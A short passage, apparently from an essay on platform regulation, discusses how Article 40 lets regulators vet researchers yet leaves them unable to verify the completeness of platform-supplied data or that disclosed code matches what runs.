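Article 40 avoids part of this problem by letting a regulator, not the platform, decide who qualifies. However, the platform still supplies the data, and the researcher may have no way to tell whether it is complete. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs. They can test a disclosure only by comparing it with what users receive, which requires the scripts, fake accounts and volunteers that platforms' terms often forbid.
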